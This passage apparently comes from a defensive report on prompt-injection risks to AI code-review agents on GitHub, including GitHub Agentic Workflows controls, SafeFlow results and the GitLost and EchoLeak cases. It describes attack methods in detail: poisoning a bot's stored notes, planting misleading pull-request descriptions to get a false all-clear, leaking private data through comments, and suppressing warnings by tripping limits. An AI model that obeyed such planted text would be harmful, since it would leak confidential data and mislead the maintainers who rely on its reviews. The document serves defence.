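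The fixing agent ignores a stranger's request to loosen an access rule. But if the stranger gets the review bot to include that request in its findings, the fixing agent sees a comment from an account it trusts, even if the wording is identical. This happens because the hosting site records which account posted a comment, not whose text influenced it.

In the labelling scheme described earlier, the comment's list of possible writers includes everyone with an account on the site. When the bot posts the comment, that list is lost and only the bot's name remains. The guard policies in GitHub's specification, which set whose material an agent may use, have fields for trusted users and trusted bots. Listing a bot as trusted makes sense only if no untrusted person can influence what it writes, which isn't true of a bot that reviews public pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had a similar weakness, with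 a shared folder instead of a comment.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, studied a related problem in groups of agents that divide up a task. One agent retrieves private material, another rewrites it and a third sends it to an outsider. Each step looks ordinary, so no single agent has an obvious reason to refuse. The researchers sorted harmful tasks from four existing benchmarks into those recognisable as harmful from one agent's view and those recognisable only across several agents.

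The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for a group of agents without a defence and for the same kind of group protected by SafeFlow, the researchers' system.

| Benchmark | No defence: visible to one agent | No defence: visible only across agents | SafeFlow: visible to one agent | SafeFlow: visible only across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB (prompt injection) | 69.6 | 74.0 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
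| AgentHarm (harmful tool use) | 60.4 | 65.0 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| RedCode (risky code) | 65.8 | 70.6 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| SafeArena (harmful web tasks) | 72.0 | 77.2 | 15.8 | 18.8 |

Without a defence, attacks that could only be recognised by looking across agents succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than attacks that one agent could have recognised alone. The difference is small but consistent, though some of it may reflect harder cases, because the two groups contain different tasks. The agents also carried out about two-thirds of the harmful tasks that one of them could have recognised alone, so most of the failures in these tests don't depend on dividing the work between agents.

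These figures don't measure how often an instruction in a pull request would pass from a review bot to a fixing agent, and the tests didn't include review bots.

SafeFlow labels private data and dangerous actions, and it copies the labels whenever one agent passes text to another, even if the agent rewrites or summarises it. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside, until it has checked the whole path. This cut the average attack success rate across the four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7%. The protected agents completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without protection.

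In one variation, Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven types of label pass from one agent to the next, and left the detection of dangerous actions within each agent unchanged. The attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. The review bot's comment on a hosting site carries none of these labels, so a fixing agent that reads the comment has even less information than the agents in that test.

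SafeFlow's rules are also better suited to stopping the leak of the customer name than the false all-clear. They block private data on its way to an outsider, and they check that a destructive write is needed for the task and has an authorised target. If the company's third workflow were an agent protected by SafeFlow, merging a small change after a favourable review would probably pass both checks. Part of SafeFlow is a language model that reads the retrieved text, and when the researchers planted false claims of authorisation in that text, the attack success rate rose to 15.4%.

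### Notes that outlive the review

Many agents, including Copilot's reviewer, keep notes between runs so they don't have to work out how a project fits together each time. The agent writes these notes after reading strangers' text, and later reviews depend on them. An operator may not count them among the agent's outputs, since no outsider sees them.

If the company gives its bot such a notebook, a stranger can succeed with two pull requests where one would have failed. On Monday, the stranger submits a pull request that tidies up some documentation and mentions in passing that the server now performs all permission checks. The bot records this as a fact about the project. On Thursday, the stranger submits another that removes the permission check from the client library, with a description that names only the changed file. The bot finds an explanation for the missing check in its notes and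 reports no problem.

The maintainers would find nothing misleading in Thursday's pull request. Removing the metadata before the review restored detection in the experiments on framing, but it would not help here because the false claim is already in the notebook. A mailbox can also store an injection until the agent reads it, as happened with the EchoLeak email, which stayed there until the employee asked a question.

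GitHub's specification calls this kind of attack cache poisoning. It occurs when a less trusted run writes to a shared store and a more trusted run later uses the data without checking where it came from. (The specification describes this as a violation of the Bell-LaPadula model. That model protects secrecy and allows a less privileged program to write upwards. The rule against doing so belongs to the Biba model, its counterpart for integrity.)

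To prevent cache poisoning, GitHub assigns each run one of four trust levels, which from highest to lowest are "merged", "approved", "unapproved" and "none". Each level has its own branch of the stored memory, and only runs at that level can write to it. The software also computes a short code from the workflow's guard policy and uses it to identify the stored data. If the company changes whom the workflow trusts or which repositories it covers, the code changes, which lets the software distinguish notes saved under the old policy.

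This would help an agent that prepares releases and accepts only merged code, because the agent would not pick up notes from a run that had read a stranger's text. But the workflow's policy sets the level, not the individual pull request. A review bot that has to accept pull requests from anyone would presumably run at a low level even when a maintainer opens one. Monday's and Thursday's runs would then share a branch, and the false note would still reach the second review.

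The company could treat a merge as a form of endorsement and let the bot save notes from a pull request only after a maintainer has merged it. The bot would then learn nothing from rejected work, and the rule would fail against Monday's pull request if a maintainer merged the tidier documentation without checking the remark about the server.

### Maintainers who read the comment

A person is often the last to read a change before it becomes part of the product. Legit Security's researchers got Duo to present a malicious merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) as safe, to recommend code that included a malicious package, and to describe a link to a fake login page as trustworthy. The bot in the running example could write any of this in a comment. It can't install a package or type a password, but a maintainer who follows its advice can, and that advice appears under the name of the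 company's own bot.

The Duo demonstrations establish what an assistant can be made to write. They don't measure whether a developer would believe it, and that makes a large difference to the risk. Let b be the probability that the bot approves a particular harmful change. Let m₁ be the probability that the maintainers merge the change after an approval, and m₀ the probability that they merge it after a warning. Then

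P(merge) = b × m₁ + (1 − b) × m₀

If an attacker raises the bot's approval rate b by Δb, the chance of a merge rises by Δb × (m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the chances that maintainers merge a harmful change after an approval and after a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that m₁ is 40% and m₀ is 5%. If a misleading description raises the approval rate from 10% to 75%, the chance of a merge goes from 8.5% to about 31%. If maintainers ignore the bot, m₁ equals m₀ and the attack doesn't change the chance of a merge.

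The difference m₁ − m₀ also measures how much the maintainers rely on the bot, so a company can't reduce it to zero and still benefit from the reviews. The earlier rule of ignoring the bot's approvals would lower m₁, but it would also eliminate most of the time savings.

The research on framing estimates b. Estimating the other two quantities requires an experiment in which maintainers review the same harmful changes, each randomly assigned to see a false approval, an accurate warning or no comment. If maintainers merge more harmful changes after a false approval than with no comment, the manipulated bot has left the project worse off than having no bot. The experiment should also include harmless changes, since maintainers who reject everything would otherwise look careful.

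Maintainers who get used to frequent false alarms might start merging changes despite a warning. A stranger could speed this up by provoking false alarms on other people's pull requests. In the formula, m₀ would rise, and harmful changes would be merged more often even when the bot correctly flagged them.

A comment is also harder to doubt when its real source is hidden. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot left the outsider's email out of its sources, so the employee had no reason to suspect the answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the only visible trace would have looked like a broken link or image. A maintainer can at least see that a stranger wrote the pull request. But the bot may also have read a linked issue by someone else, or its own notes from Monday, and the comment might not mention either.

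Academic peer review has the same problem when a reviewer hands the work to an agent. The paper's author wants a favourable verdict and can try to influence the agent by putting hidden instructions or flattering claims in the text. An editor usually has several reviews to compare, so a manipulated one might stand out. This protection is weaker if the reviewers all use similar models, because the same passage could mislead them all. Copilot's newest reviewer has the same limitation, because its several AI reviewers all examine the same pull request.

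## Limiting what the agent can read and who can address it

The review bot can't publish a customer's name that it never received, even if an attacker controls every word of its comment. A filter on finished comments, by contrast, has to recognise the name in whatever form the model wrote it, and an instruction to keep the name secret works only if the model obeys.

In information theory this follows from the data-processing inequality. Let S be the private data, R everything the bot receives during a run, and C the comment. If S can affect the comment only through what the bot receives, then

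I(S; C) ≤ I(S; R)

where I measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. When nothing the bot receives depends on the private data, the right-hand side is zero. The comment then reveals nothing private, even though 1,000 characters have room for thousands of bits.

There is no equivalent guarantee against a false all-clear. A useful verdict has to depend on the stranger's code, so restricting what the bot reads can reduce the stranger's influence but not remove it.

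### Keys the agent never holds

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, access keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner can read. GitHub built its Agentic Workflows so that the agent works without holding any keys:

1. The runner starts the agent in its own container, on a private network where a firewall controls access to the internet.
2. When the agent needs the language model, it sends the request to a proxy in another container. The proxy holds the model provider's key and passes the request on.
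3. When the agent wants to read a pull request, it asks a gateway in a third container. The gateway starts the GitHub tool server, which holds the GitHub token, fetches the text and returns it.
4. When the agent wants to post a comment, it can only submit a proposal, which a later job checks and posts.

In Comment and Control and in Microsoft's lab test, the agent found an Anthropic key in the environment of a running process. GitHub's arrangement would have kept that key in a container the agent couldn't open.

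The proxy prevents theft of the key but not its use. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns operators not to rely on the proxy to check who is calling, because code already running in the agent's container can send requests through it. The GitHub token poses a similar problem, which matters more for the review bot. The bot can't read the token, but the tool server will use it to fetch any file the token gives access to. If that includes files in the private repository, the bot can still learn Halden Bank's request limit.

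GitHub's engineers admit a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other programs already installed on the runner. Reinstalling them inside the agent's container would duplicate set-up work and mean opening the firewall to more sites. GitHub instead lets the agent see the runner's file system, mostly read-only, and covers selected folders with empty ones. Secrets on the runner therefore stay hidden only if the right folders are covered. A token that an earlier step left in an unexpected place, like the one in the Codex workflow described above, might remain readable.

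The bot in the running example only reads files, so it doesn't need the compilers or most of the file system. The company would face the trade-off if it let the bot run code, which the reviewers that best resisted false descriptions were able to do.

Developers sometimes save keys in a repository by mistake, and even a bot that only reads can access them, because a separate container doesn't protect keys in files the bot may open. The protections also don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a team adds to the workflow, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

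### A run that can read only the public repository

By default, an agent in GitHub's system can read the repository it runs in and all public repositories. It can read other private repositories only if the operator supplies extra credentials. A workflow like the one in GitLost is therefore possible only if someone has widened the agent's access, as the company in the running example did on purpose.

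Two settings control that access. The operator can limit the token to chosen repositories, and can also set a list of allowed repositories, which the gateway enforces. Setting the list to `current` allows only the repository where the workflow runs. If the operator omits the list, the gateway allows every repository the token can open.

The token is the stronger of the two because GitHub's servers enforce its limits, whatever happens on the runner. But it is easy to overlook, because an operator can store a token under a reserved name and the software will use it without any mention in the workflow file. A maintainer who checked only that file could believe the bot reads one repository when it can read dozens. Setting the list to `current` guards against this mistake.

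Suppose the company uses both limits, and a stranger's issue then takes complete control of the model, as in GitLost. The bot's request for the server's configuration fails. The bot posts whatever else the attacker wants, but the attacker can get back only what was already public. The leak needs the stranger's text to reach the bot, private data the bot can read, and a comment anyone can read. Here the private data is missing, so the leak fails even if the model refuses nothing.

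A public repository can have private records, such as security scanner alerts and draft security advisories. GitHub's default set of reading tools leaves these out, and the company running the bot should keep them out of any run that a stranger can influence. It should also keep the bot's notes separate from those of agents that read private code.

With this restriction, the bot can no longer do work that needs both repositories. It can't compare the new retry interval with the server's limits, tell whether an internal program still uses a function that a contributor wants to delete, or connect a public bug report with an internal one.

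The company can recover some of this. It could publish the server's general request limits in the public repository, without customers' names, and let the bot check changes against them. The company would then be deciding what to declassify before any stranger's text arrives. It could also have a second bot compare merged code with the server and report on a private page. These warnings would still arrive before a release, as the company wants, although developers may have to undo some merged changes. The second bot would also read text that strangers wrote, so the private page must not load outside images.

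A more ambitious option is to let the agent read both repositories and have the software stop private data from leaving. GitHub Next says that its system labels data from private repositories but does not yet prevent leaks, so filtering by trust "cannot prevent leaks across repos". GitHub may since have narrowed this gap. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the general release of 28 October added enclaves intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. The article doesn't explain how data is cleared to leave an enclave. Until the company has tested this, a narrow token is the safer choice.

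### Who may start the bot

An operator can also decide whose actions start a run. By default, these are people with the admin, maintainer or write role, according to Libre-Chip's *github agentic workflows*, a copy of GitHub's instruction file for agents. A job checks the person's role before the agent starts and skips the whole run if the check fails.

With this default, a stranger who opens a pull request gets no automatic review. A maintainer has to look at the page first and start the bot. This takes a little of the maintainer's time and makes reviews much slower, since contributors would no longer get comments within a couple of minutes. It also makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying variations until one works.

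Restricting who can start the bot can also save money. Rojas reports a default limit of $10 a run, so if anyone could start the bot, a stranger who opened a hundred pull requests could cost the company up to $1,000.

Role checks test who started the run, but someone else may have written the text the agent reads. In GitLost, an automation started the workflow by assigning the issue, and the agent then read what the attacker had written. A maintainer who asks the bot to review a stranger's pull request also starts a run on someone else's text. Role checks reduce the number of attempts, but they don't filter what the agent reads once a run starts.

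A project can go further and refuse to run the bot on pull requests from forks. Only people with write access can put a branch in the project's own repository, so the remaining pull requests come from people the project already trusts. This rule keeps nearly all outsiders' code away from the bot, including the honest work the company wanted it to review.

### GitHub's four integrity levels

Integrity filtering applies to each piece of text instead of to the run. When the agent requests a discussion, the gateway assigns each item a trust level, removes items below a minimum level and passes only the rest to the model. It logs each removal. GitHub's reference page lists the following levels.

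| Minimum level | What qualifies | What the review bot could read |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them | Only work the company has already accepted |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from a fork; recognised bots; everything in private repositories | Colleagues' open pull requests as well |
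| Unapproved | Items by past contributors and by first-time contributors | Many outsiders' pull requests as well |
| None | Everything else, including items by accounts with no history | Every pull request and comment |

Below these is "blocked", for accounts that the operator has named. The gateway always removes their text.

GitHub has already changed the defaults once. Its *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March announced that a minimum of "approved" for public repositories would replace an older automatic lockdown. Private repositories have no filter unless the operator sets one. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance also gives "approved" as the public default, and Rojas mentions no change to the levels in the October release.

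At that default, the bot would not see the stranger's pull request if it requested it from the gateway. This would prevent both the leak and the false all-clear, but the bot could not review the pull request. GitHub recommends "merged" or "approved" for code review, and GitHub Next recommends "merged". An agent set to "merged" can look for problems in code the company has already accepted, but it can't help a maintainer decide what to accept, which is the bot's purpose in the running example.

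GitHub's own triage agents ran into this drawback. The *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-04-01* (2026), an automated log report, records that the filter removed items 174 times on 31 March and 265 times the next day. One workflow for sorting new issues accounted for 54% of the removals. The agents kept requesting issues filed by outsiders, and the filter kept removing them. Two issues came up in nearly every run of some workflows, so there were far fewer affected issues than removals.

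The maintenance workflow in GitHub's example uses "unapproved" to avoid this problem. That setting excludes accounts with no history, but a patient attacker can get past it, because first-time contributors already qualify and anyone who gets a harmless correction merged becomes a past contributor.

Maintainers can also raise a single item to "approved" by adding a label the company has chosen. The label endorses the item only for the bot to read. This requires less of a maintainer than approving the code, so it partly avoids the earlier objection that a maintainer who could vouch for a pull request would have little need of a bot. A quick look can catch an open attempt to give the bot orders, but it probably won't catch a plausible false claim about where a permission check went.

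The company has to use these labels carefully:

- None of the five rules GitHub lists for calculating an item's level checks whether the author edited it after a maintainer added the label. The company should remove the label after every edit and look again.
- No agent should be able to add the label. Otherwise a stranger could persuade a labelling agent to endorse their pull request.
- GitHub can also treat a maintainer's emoji reaction as an endorsement. If a team turns this on, the default reactions are a thumbs-up and a heart, so a maintainer who was only being friendly could raise a stranger's comment to "approved".

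The levels depend on who GitHub records as the author, who isn't always the real source of the text. GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved, so if a program copies customers' emails into private issues, those emails count as approved too. GitHub Next also acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets the maintainer's level.

Some text may also reach the agent without passing through the filter. GitHub says the filter acts on requests for GitHub content. A separate step cleans the text of the issue or pull request that started the run, and another copies the repository's files to the runner. If that copy includes the stranger's branch, the agent can read it from disk. The company should therefore test its settings with an account that has no role in the project and check what the model received.

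Steps that run before the agent need the same attention. GitHub filters these steps' requests by minimum level and repository but doesn't apply the list of blocked users. If the company blocks a colleague's stolen account, an early step could still collect that account's comments and save them in a file for the agent.

### Withholding hidden text, titles and descriptions

Text that web browsers don't display is the easiest thing to withhold, because it adds nothing to a discussion between people.

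GitHub's cleaning step doesn't remove all such text. It changes the angle brackets around HTML tags into parentheses, so a hidden comment becomes ordinary text in parentheses. The tags no longer work as HTML, but the model still reads the words. The same step replaces links to unapproved sites with the word "redacted", strips control characters and cuts very long submissions. An operator who wants hidden comments gone would need to delete them separately. This would remove little that the bot needs, since the usual legitimate use of these comments is to tell contributors how to fill in a form.

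The company can't clean the code change in this way. Brackets and unusual characters can affect what a program does, so a reviewer needs to see exactly what the contributor submitted.

Withholding the title, description and commit messages has more effect on the verdict. In the experiment described earlier, removing the metadata and code comments restored detection in every case where the framing had caused the miss. The bot can still look for dangerous code without them, but it can't check whether the change does what its author intended. If a contributor shortens the retry interval from 30 seconds to 5, the bot can't tell from the code alone whether that was deliberate or a typo.

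A description can also help expose a bad change. A pull request that claims to correct spelling but edits the permission checks deserves suspicion, and removing the description would hide that mismatch from the reviewer. In the tests on review products, Claude Code rejected one harmful change only when its description made a false claim of this kind.

The experiment included no harmless changes, so the size of this drawback is unknown. A company could measure it by running the bot on its own old pull requests with and without metadata, including changes that turned out to be sound.

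One compromise is to take the statement of purpose from someone other than the contributor. If a maintainer has already opened an issue asking for shorter retry intervals, the bot can read that issue and ignore the contributor's explanation. This works for planned changes, but not when a stranger finds and fixes a problem nobody had reported.

Another is to review each pull request twice. The bot first sees only the code and records its findings. It then reads the description and may add questions or mark a finding as disputed, but the software doesn't let it delete anything. In the running example, the maintainers would see both the missing permission check and the contributor's explanation for it. This requires a second run for every pull request and gives maintainers more findings to read. The company would need to test whether the first pass is accurate enough to justify the extra work.

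### Projects that depend on strangers

An open-source maintainer could object that these rules defeat the purpose of the project, since open-source projects exist partly to accept work from strangers. A bot that reviews only colleagues' code can't help with the pull requests that most need a second review, so maintainers would have to read those alone.

The objection holds for filtering by author. It is much weaker against removing keys and limiting read access, because neither requires the project to turn anybody away. A purely public project loses almost nothing by limiting its bot to public code. The company in the running example loses its early warnings about the server, but strangers can contribute as before.

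Such a project can reasonably let the bot read every pull request, with the minimum level set to "none", and give it no private data. GitHub advises projects using this level to ensure that a workflow's outputs "are not directly applied without review". For the company, this means that no other workflow may merge a change merely because the bot reported no problems.

That arrangement stops strangers from using the comment to extract private data, but they can still affect the verdict. If a project hides the description, the bot can still read the code comments. The project can hide those too, but then the bot also loses explanations that honest contributors wrote. The bot would still see the names of functions and variables, which it needs to follow the program, and a contributor can use a name such as `duplicate_permission_check` to make a claim about the function.

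The attacker can also change how the code works. Withholding the metadata would not have stopped the code-only attacks that Gong and colleagues tested, because the reviewer has to read the code.

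## Limiting and checking what the agent writes

If a stranger's text takes control of the model, the company can still stop the comment before anyone sees it. GitHub's agent workflows do this with safe outputs, where the agent only proposes a write and a separate job checks the proposal and carries it out. The checks work well on things software can recognise, such as a known access key, but are much less effective against an ordinary false sentence.

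### From proposal to posted comment

Suppose the company runs its review bot on GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub's specification for safe outputs and GitHub's description of the wider security design set out this process:

1. The agent calls a tool named `add_comment` and supplies the text. Its token can only read, so the call does nothing except submit a proposal.
2. A gateway running beside the agent checks that the proposal has the right fields and isn't too long, then adds it to a file.
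3. When the agent finishes, a step searches the stored files for the workflow's own secrets and blanks them out. The job then uploads the files to GitHub's storage for workflow results, which GitHub calls artifacts.
4. A second job downloads the proposal and asks another model to look for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious patches. (A patch is a set of code changes, so that last check matters mainly for agents that write code.)
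5. A third job, which has permission to comment, enforces the limits on number and destination, cleans the text and posts what remains.

An attacker who controls the agent can't skip these steps by contacting GitHub directly, because the agent never holds a token with write access. The proposal also has a fixed structure, so ordinary software can inspect it before it takes effect.

But storing the proposal creates a second copy of the text, and blocking the comment doesn't delete that copy. GitHub keeps prompts, outputs and logs as downloadable artifacts so that operators can investigate problems. On a public repository, any signed-in user can normally download them. If the second model blocks a comment that names Halden Bank, the name may still be in a file that the stranger can download. The company should test whether an account with no role in the project can download these files.

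### Limits on type, number and destination

The operator chooses which kinds of write the agent may propose, and the company would allow only comments. But every workflow includes a few system tools for reporting problems. One of them, `report_incomplete`, lets the agent report that it could not do its task, for example because a tool server crashed. It accepts up to 65,000 characters of detail for the workflow's log, and by default the software also opens or updates an issue about the failure. The company's bot could therefore cause a public write other than a comment unless the company turns off these issues, which it can do even though it can't remove the tool.

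Under the May 2026 version of the specification, if an operator allows no writes, the compiler adds permission to create one issue. The compiler turns the operator's file into the jobs that GitHub runs, so an operator who wants an agent that writes nothing should check the compiled workflow as well as the file they wrote.

The default limit is one comment per run. If the agent proposes more, the software rejects all of them, including the first. This avoids half-finished sets of writes, but an attacker whose pull request would have received a warning could suppress it by making the bot exceed its limit. Maintainers should therefore treat a missing review as a failed check.

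The limit also applies to each run separately, so a stranger who opens 50 pull requests can still get 50 comments.

The agent can write only to the repository where the workflow runs, unless the operator lists others by exact name. In the October 2026 version, GitHub also requires tests to confirm that a comment goes to the item that started the run, unless the operator has fixed another destination or let the agent choose. Under this rule, text in one pull request can't make the agent post on another.

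Each comment may contain up to 65,536 characters, 10 mentions of other users and 50 links. The gateway reports any violation to the model so that it can correct the comment, and the write job checks the limits again. By the earlier calculation, a comment of the maximum length has room for about 3,000 access keys. The leak and the false all-clear in the running example each need only one short comment on the expected pull request, so these limits would not stop either.

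### Cleaning the text

The specification lists specific changes that the write job makes to every comment. The table gives the main rules from the May version.

| Part of the comment | What the software does | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible and control characters | Removes them | Text that programs read but people can't see |
| Link types | Keeps web and email links and replaces others with a notice | Links that run code in the reader's browser |
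| Web addresses in links and images | Replaces those outside the operator's list of approved domains, if there is one | Fake login pages; images that carry data out |
| A command at the start of the comment | Adds a backslash so that other software ignores it | Comments that set off other programs |
| Mentions of users | Adds a space unless the operator has approved the name | Unwanted notifications |
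| HTML | Removes hidden comments and disables dangerous tags | Hidden instructions; code that runs in the page |

These rules block some of the ways a comment can do harm after the bot posts it, but they don't remove instructions written in plain language. For example, if the bot's comment asks a second agent to loosen an access rule, the request contains no command symbol or hidden text for the software to find.

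The specification also prohibits cleaning code, because an added space or backslash could change its meaning. Browsers don't load images from addresses inside code blocks, so this exception doesn't allow the image leak. But a person can still copy the address, another agent can still read it, and a password formatted as code stays in the comment.

The rule on web addresses is the least certain. Under the specification, the list of approved domains is empty by default, and an empty list means the software does not filter domains. GitHub's account of its security design suggests stricter filtering, because it mentions "output sanitization to remove URLs". The description of the wider design says domains approved for network access also apply to content cleaning, though it mainly covers text entering the agent. The company can settle the question for its own workflow by having the bot propose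 a link to a harmless site that isn't on any list.

The choice of approved domains also matters. The specification's examples include `*.github.io`, which approves every site under that address. GitHub lets any user publish a website there, so an attacker could easily publish a page on an approved domain. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws described earlier also relied on approved domains. The company would be safer listing the exact address of its own documentation.

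### Finding secrets

The redaction step reads the workflow file and collects the names of the secrets it uses. It then searches the stored files for the secrets' exact values and replaces each with its first three characters and a row of asterisks. It runs even if an earlier step has failed.

This reliably finds keys that the workflow refers to, as long as the model hasn't changed them. It can't find a password that a developer saved in the private repository, because the workflow never refers to that password.

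According to the specification, pattern-based scanning also looks for strings that resemble credentials, but it is only moderately effective because it can miss new formats. It isn't clear where in the process this scanning happens. The glossary says cleaning removes credential patterns, but neither of the specification's two detailed lists of cleaning rules includes this step.

An operator can add a dedicated scanner to the job that runs the second model. GitHub's documentation shows how to do this with TruffleHog, which searches for credentials. The example sets TruffleHog to report only credentials it has confirmed still work. This keeps false alarms low, but TruffleHog would miss a password for an internal server it can't reach.

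For customer names, the company could instead add a step that compares each proposed comment with its customer list. The step should run in the later job, so that the agent never has access to the list. It would catch a bank's name, but not a description that lets a knowledgeable reader identify the bank.

### Three comments on their way through

Suppose the bot proposes one of these comments:

- The first says that a test will fail because the staging server expects the password `harbour-lantern-42`, which the bot found in the private repository.
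- The second recommends a replacement for one of the project's functions and links to a site that nobody at the company knows.
- The third is the false all-clear about the removed permission check.

| Step | Password | Unknown link | False all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on type, number, destination and size | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Redaction of the workflow's secrets | Passes, because the workflow doesn't use this password | Passes | Passes |
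| Second model | Should flag a leaked secret, but might miss it | Might flag signs of injection | Probably passes |
| Cleaning | Passes | Removes the address if the company has listed approved domains | Passes |

If the first comment had contained a token that the workflow uses, redaction would have blanked it out before the comment reached the second model. Redaction would not blank out a password from the private repository, so only the second model or a scanner that the company has added could catch it.

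In the second comment, the software removes the address but keeps the surrounding words, so maintainers would still read the advice to replace a sound function.

The third comment gets through because its wording is harmless. The same sentence would be a correct and useful review of a pull request that had left the permission check in place. Telling the two cases apart requires examining the stranger's code, which none of these steps does reliably. The patch that the second model receives contains only the agent's own changes, and this bot makes none.

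GitHub acknowledges this in both the May and October versions of its specification. Both describe the residual risk, meaning the harm still possible when a protection works as designed, as "Agent may generate legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits."

For this remaining risk, the specification recommends monitoring workflows, looking for anomalies and reviewing them periodically. All of these can happen after the bot has posted, which would be too late to prevent a leak. They could still catch a false all-clear before the company releases the code.

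### A second model as a guard

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the second model's check, which runs whenever a workflow uses safe outputs unless the operator turns it off. The model receives the workflow's prompt and the agent's proposed writes, and outputs yes or no for each of three threats: a prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious patch. If any result is yes, the workflow fails and posts nothing. It also posts nothing if the check breaks down.

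A second model that checks the agent's output can catch things that fixed rules miss. It might identify a password from the surrounding sentence, or detect that a bot instructed to review code has started listing the contents of private files. Its task is also simpler than the first model's, because it only has to look for threats, not write a helpful review.

However, the attacker can influence what GitHub's check reads. The proposed comment comes from an agent that has read the stranger's text, and the workflow's prompt may also contain some of that text. The design by Ying and colleagues, described earlier, keeps raw outside text away from its second model for this reason. GitHub's check can't do the same and still look for injected instructions in the original context.

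By default, the check also uses the same AI engine as the agent. This may weaken it, because a passage that has misled a model once is more likely to mislead it again. Let a be the probability that the agent writes a harmful comment, and m the probability that the check misses the comment once the agent has written it. Then

P(harmful comment posted) = a × m

As a made-up example, suppose an attack succeeds against the agent 10% of the time. If the check misses 20% of the resulting comments, the bot posts a harmful comment in 2% of attempts. If the check misses 60% because attacks that fool the agent also tend to fool the check, that rate rises to 6%. An operator who tested the check only on attacks that the agent resists would not see this difference.

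The company can use a different engine for the check, which should make shared mistakes less common and would help most with injected instructions. A persuasive description might still mislead both models without either making a technical mistake, because the second model isn't asked whether the review is correct. The operator can add that question to its instructions, but would also have to supply the code change. The check would then become a second reviewer, and the same claims could mislead it too.

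GitHub's documentation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the check. It does advise on handling false positives, so they evidently happen. The company would have to measure both rates on its own workflow, using harmless pull requests as well as attacks.

Even a low false-alarm rate could cause a lot of work, because most pull requests are honest. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 pull requests contain attacks, and that the check detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. It would raise about 22 alarms, of which about 20 would be false:

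0.9 × 2 + 0.02 × 998 = 1.8 + 20.0

Each false alarm leaves a contributor without a review, and a maintainer has to find out why the run failed. After 20 of them, the maintainer may be tempted to turn the check off. An attacker can also trigger the check deliberately to stop the bot from posting a warning about a harmful change, which is another reason to treat a missing review as a failure.

The specification also describes a "warn" mode, which handles each type of write differently when the check finds a threat. The software abandons a merge, but it still posts a comment, with a caution and the words "agentic threat detected" added. That could work well for a false all-clear, since maintainers would know to distrust the comment. It wouldn't help with a leaked password, because the warning would appear beside the password on a public page. A bot with access to private data should use the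 mode that blocks.

### Which checks were running in GitLost

The vulnerable workflow posted its reply with a tool named `add-comment`, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The comment type in safe outputs has the same name, so the leaked README files probably went through the process described here.

InfoQ's description of the workflow doesn't show whether the second-model check was on or which domains the workflow had approved. GitHub's documentation says the check is on by default, so Noma may have turned it off, it may have run and missed the attack, or it may have run in warn mode. Expert Insights reports that Noma published the workflow run and the issue it used, so an outsider might be able to find out.

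Of the standard checks, only the second model had a real chance of stopping the leak. The default limits would have allowed the agent's one comment on the issue that had started the run. Redaction and cleaning would have had little to change, because a README is ordinary text and usually contains no keys.

### A form instead of a comment

The company could also stop the bot from writing sentences. The bot would fill in the form described earlier, with a verdict, one of ten categories and a line number, and software would turn the answers into wording that the company had prepared. The remark about Halden Bank would become:

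> Possible problem: compatibility with the server. See line 212.

The form has no field that could hold a customer's name, a password, a link, an image or a mention, so the comment can't contain them and no filter has to detect them. A second agent that reads the comment receives none of the stranger's wording, and so no injected instructions.

As calculated earlier, the form can still leak a little in each run, and it can still give the wrong verdict.

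The maintainers no longer see the agent's reasons. From the comment above, they know where to look but not that the new retry interval would lock out a customer, so one of them has to open the server's configuration to find that out. An honest newcomer can't open the configuration and has to wait for a maintainer to explain. The form also has no place for a problem the company didn't anticipate, except perhaps a category called "other".

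The reasons a bot gives for its verdict can mislead maintainers, but they can also give maintainers specific claims to verify, which a bare "no problem found" does not. For example, some agents in the tests by Melo and colleagues repeated a contributor's claim that the deleted check existed elsewhere. A maintainer who reads that claim can look for the check and, if it is missing, reject the verdict.

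Safe outputs already supports some fixed choices. An agent can add labels only if they already exist in the repository. It can also submit a formal review that approves the change, requests changes or only comments. Formal reviews can count towards the project's requirements for merging, so the operator can restrict the agent to the "comment" type. A manipulated bot then can't supply an approval that the hosting site counts, but the text of its review can still say that the code is safe.

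A compromise is to publish the form, which contains no free text, and put the full explanation on a private page for maintainers, with outside images turned off. Maintainers would then have to rewrite some explanations for contributors without revealing anything private. The form could also quote the line it refers to, as long as software, not the model, copies that line from the public pull request.

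### Approval by a person

GitHub's specification argues against having a person approve every write, because approvals "create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose". Whether this objection is fair depends on what the person has to check.

Checking for private data is fairly quick, because the person only has to read one comment and see whether it mentions anything from the private repository. But they need to know the private material well enough to recognise it, since "40 requests a minute" looks like a harmless technical detail to anyone who doesn't know where it came from.

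Checking whether the comment is correct takes much longer, because the person has to review the code, which is the work the company bought the bot to reduce. Suppose the project receives 30 pull requests a day. If reading a comment for private data takes one minute and reviewing a change takes 15, the privacy check takes half an hour a day and the correctness check takes seven and a half hours.

Approval is therefore most useful against leaks, and the company could save time by requiring it only when the bot has opened private files during the run. The approver should also understand that approving a comment means only that it is safe to publish. Otherwise, other maintainers may assume that somebody has confirmed the review.

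Even the quick check will probably become less careful over time, because nearly every comment will be harmless and the person will get used to clicking "approve". The company could measure how often the person misses a bad comment by occasionally adding a test comment that contains an invented customer's name and that the software will never post.

### Preview mode

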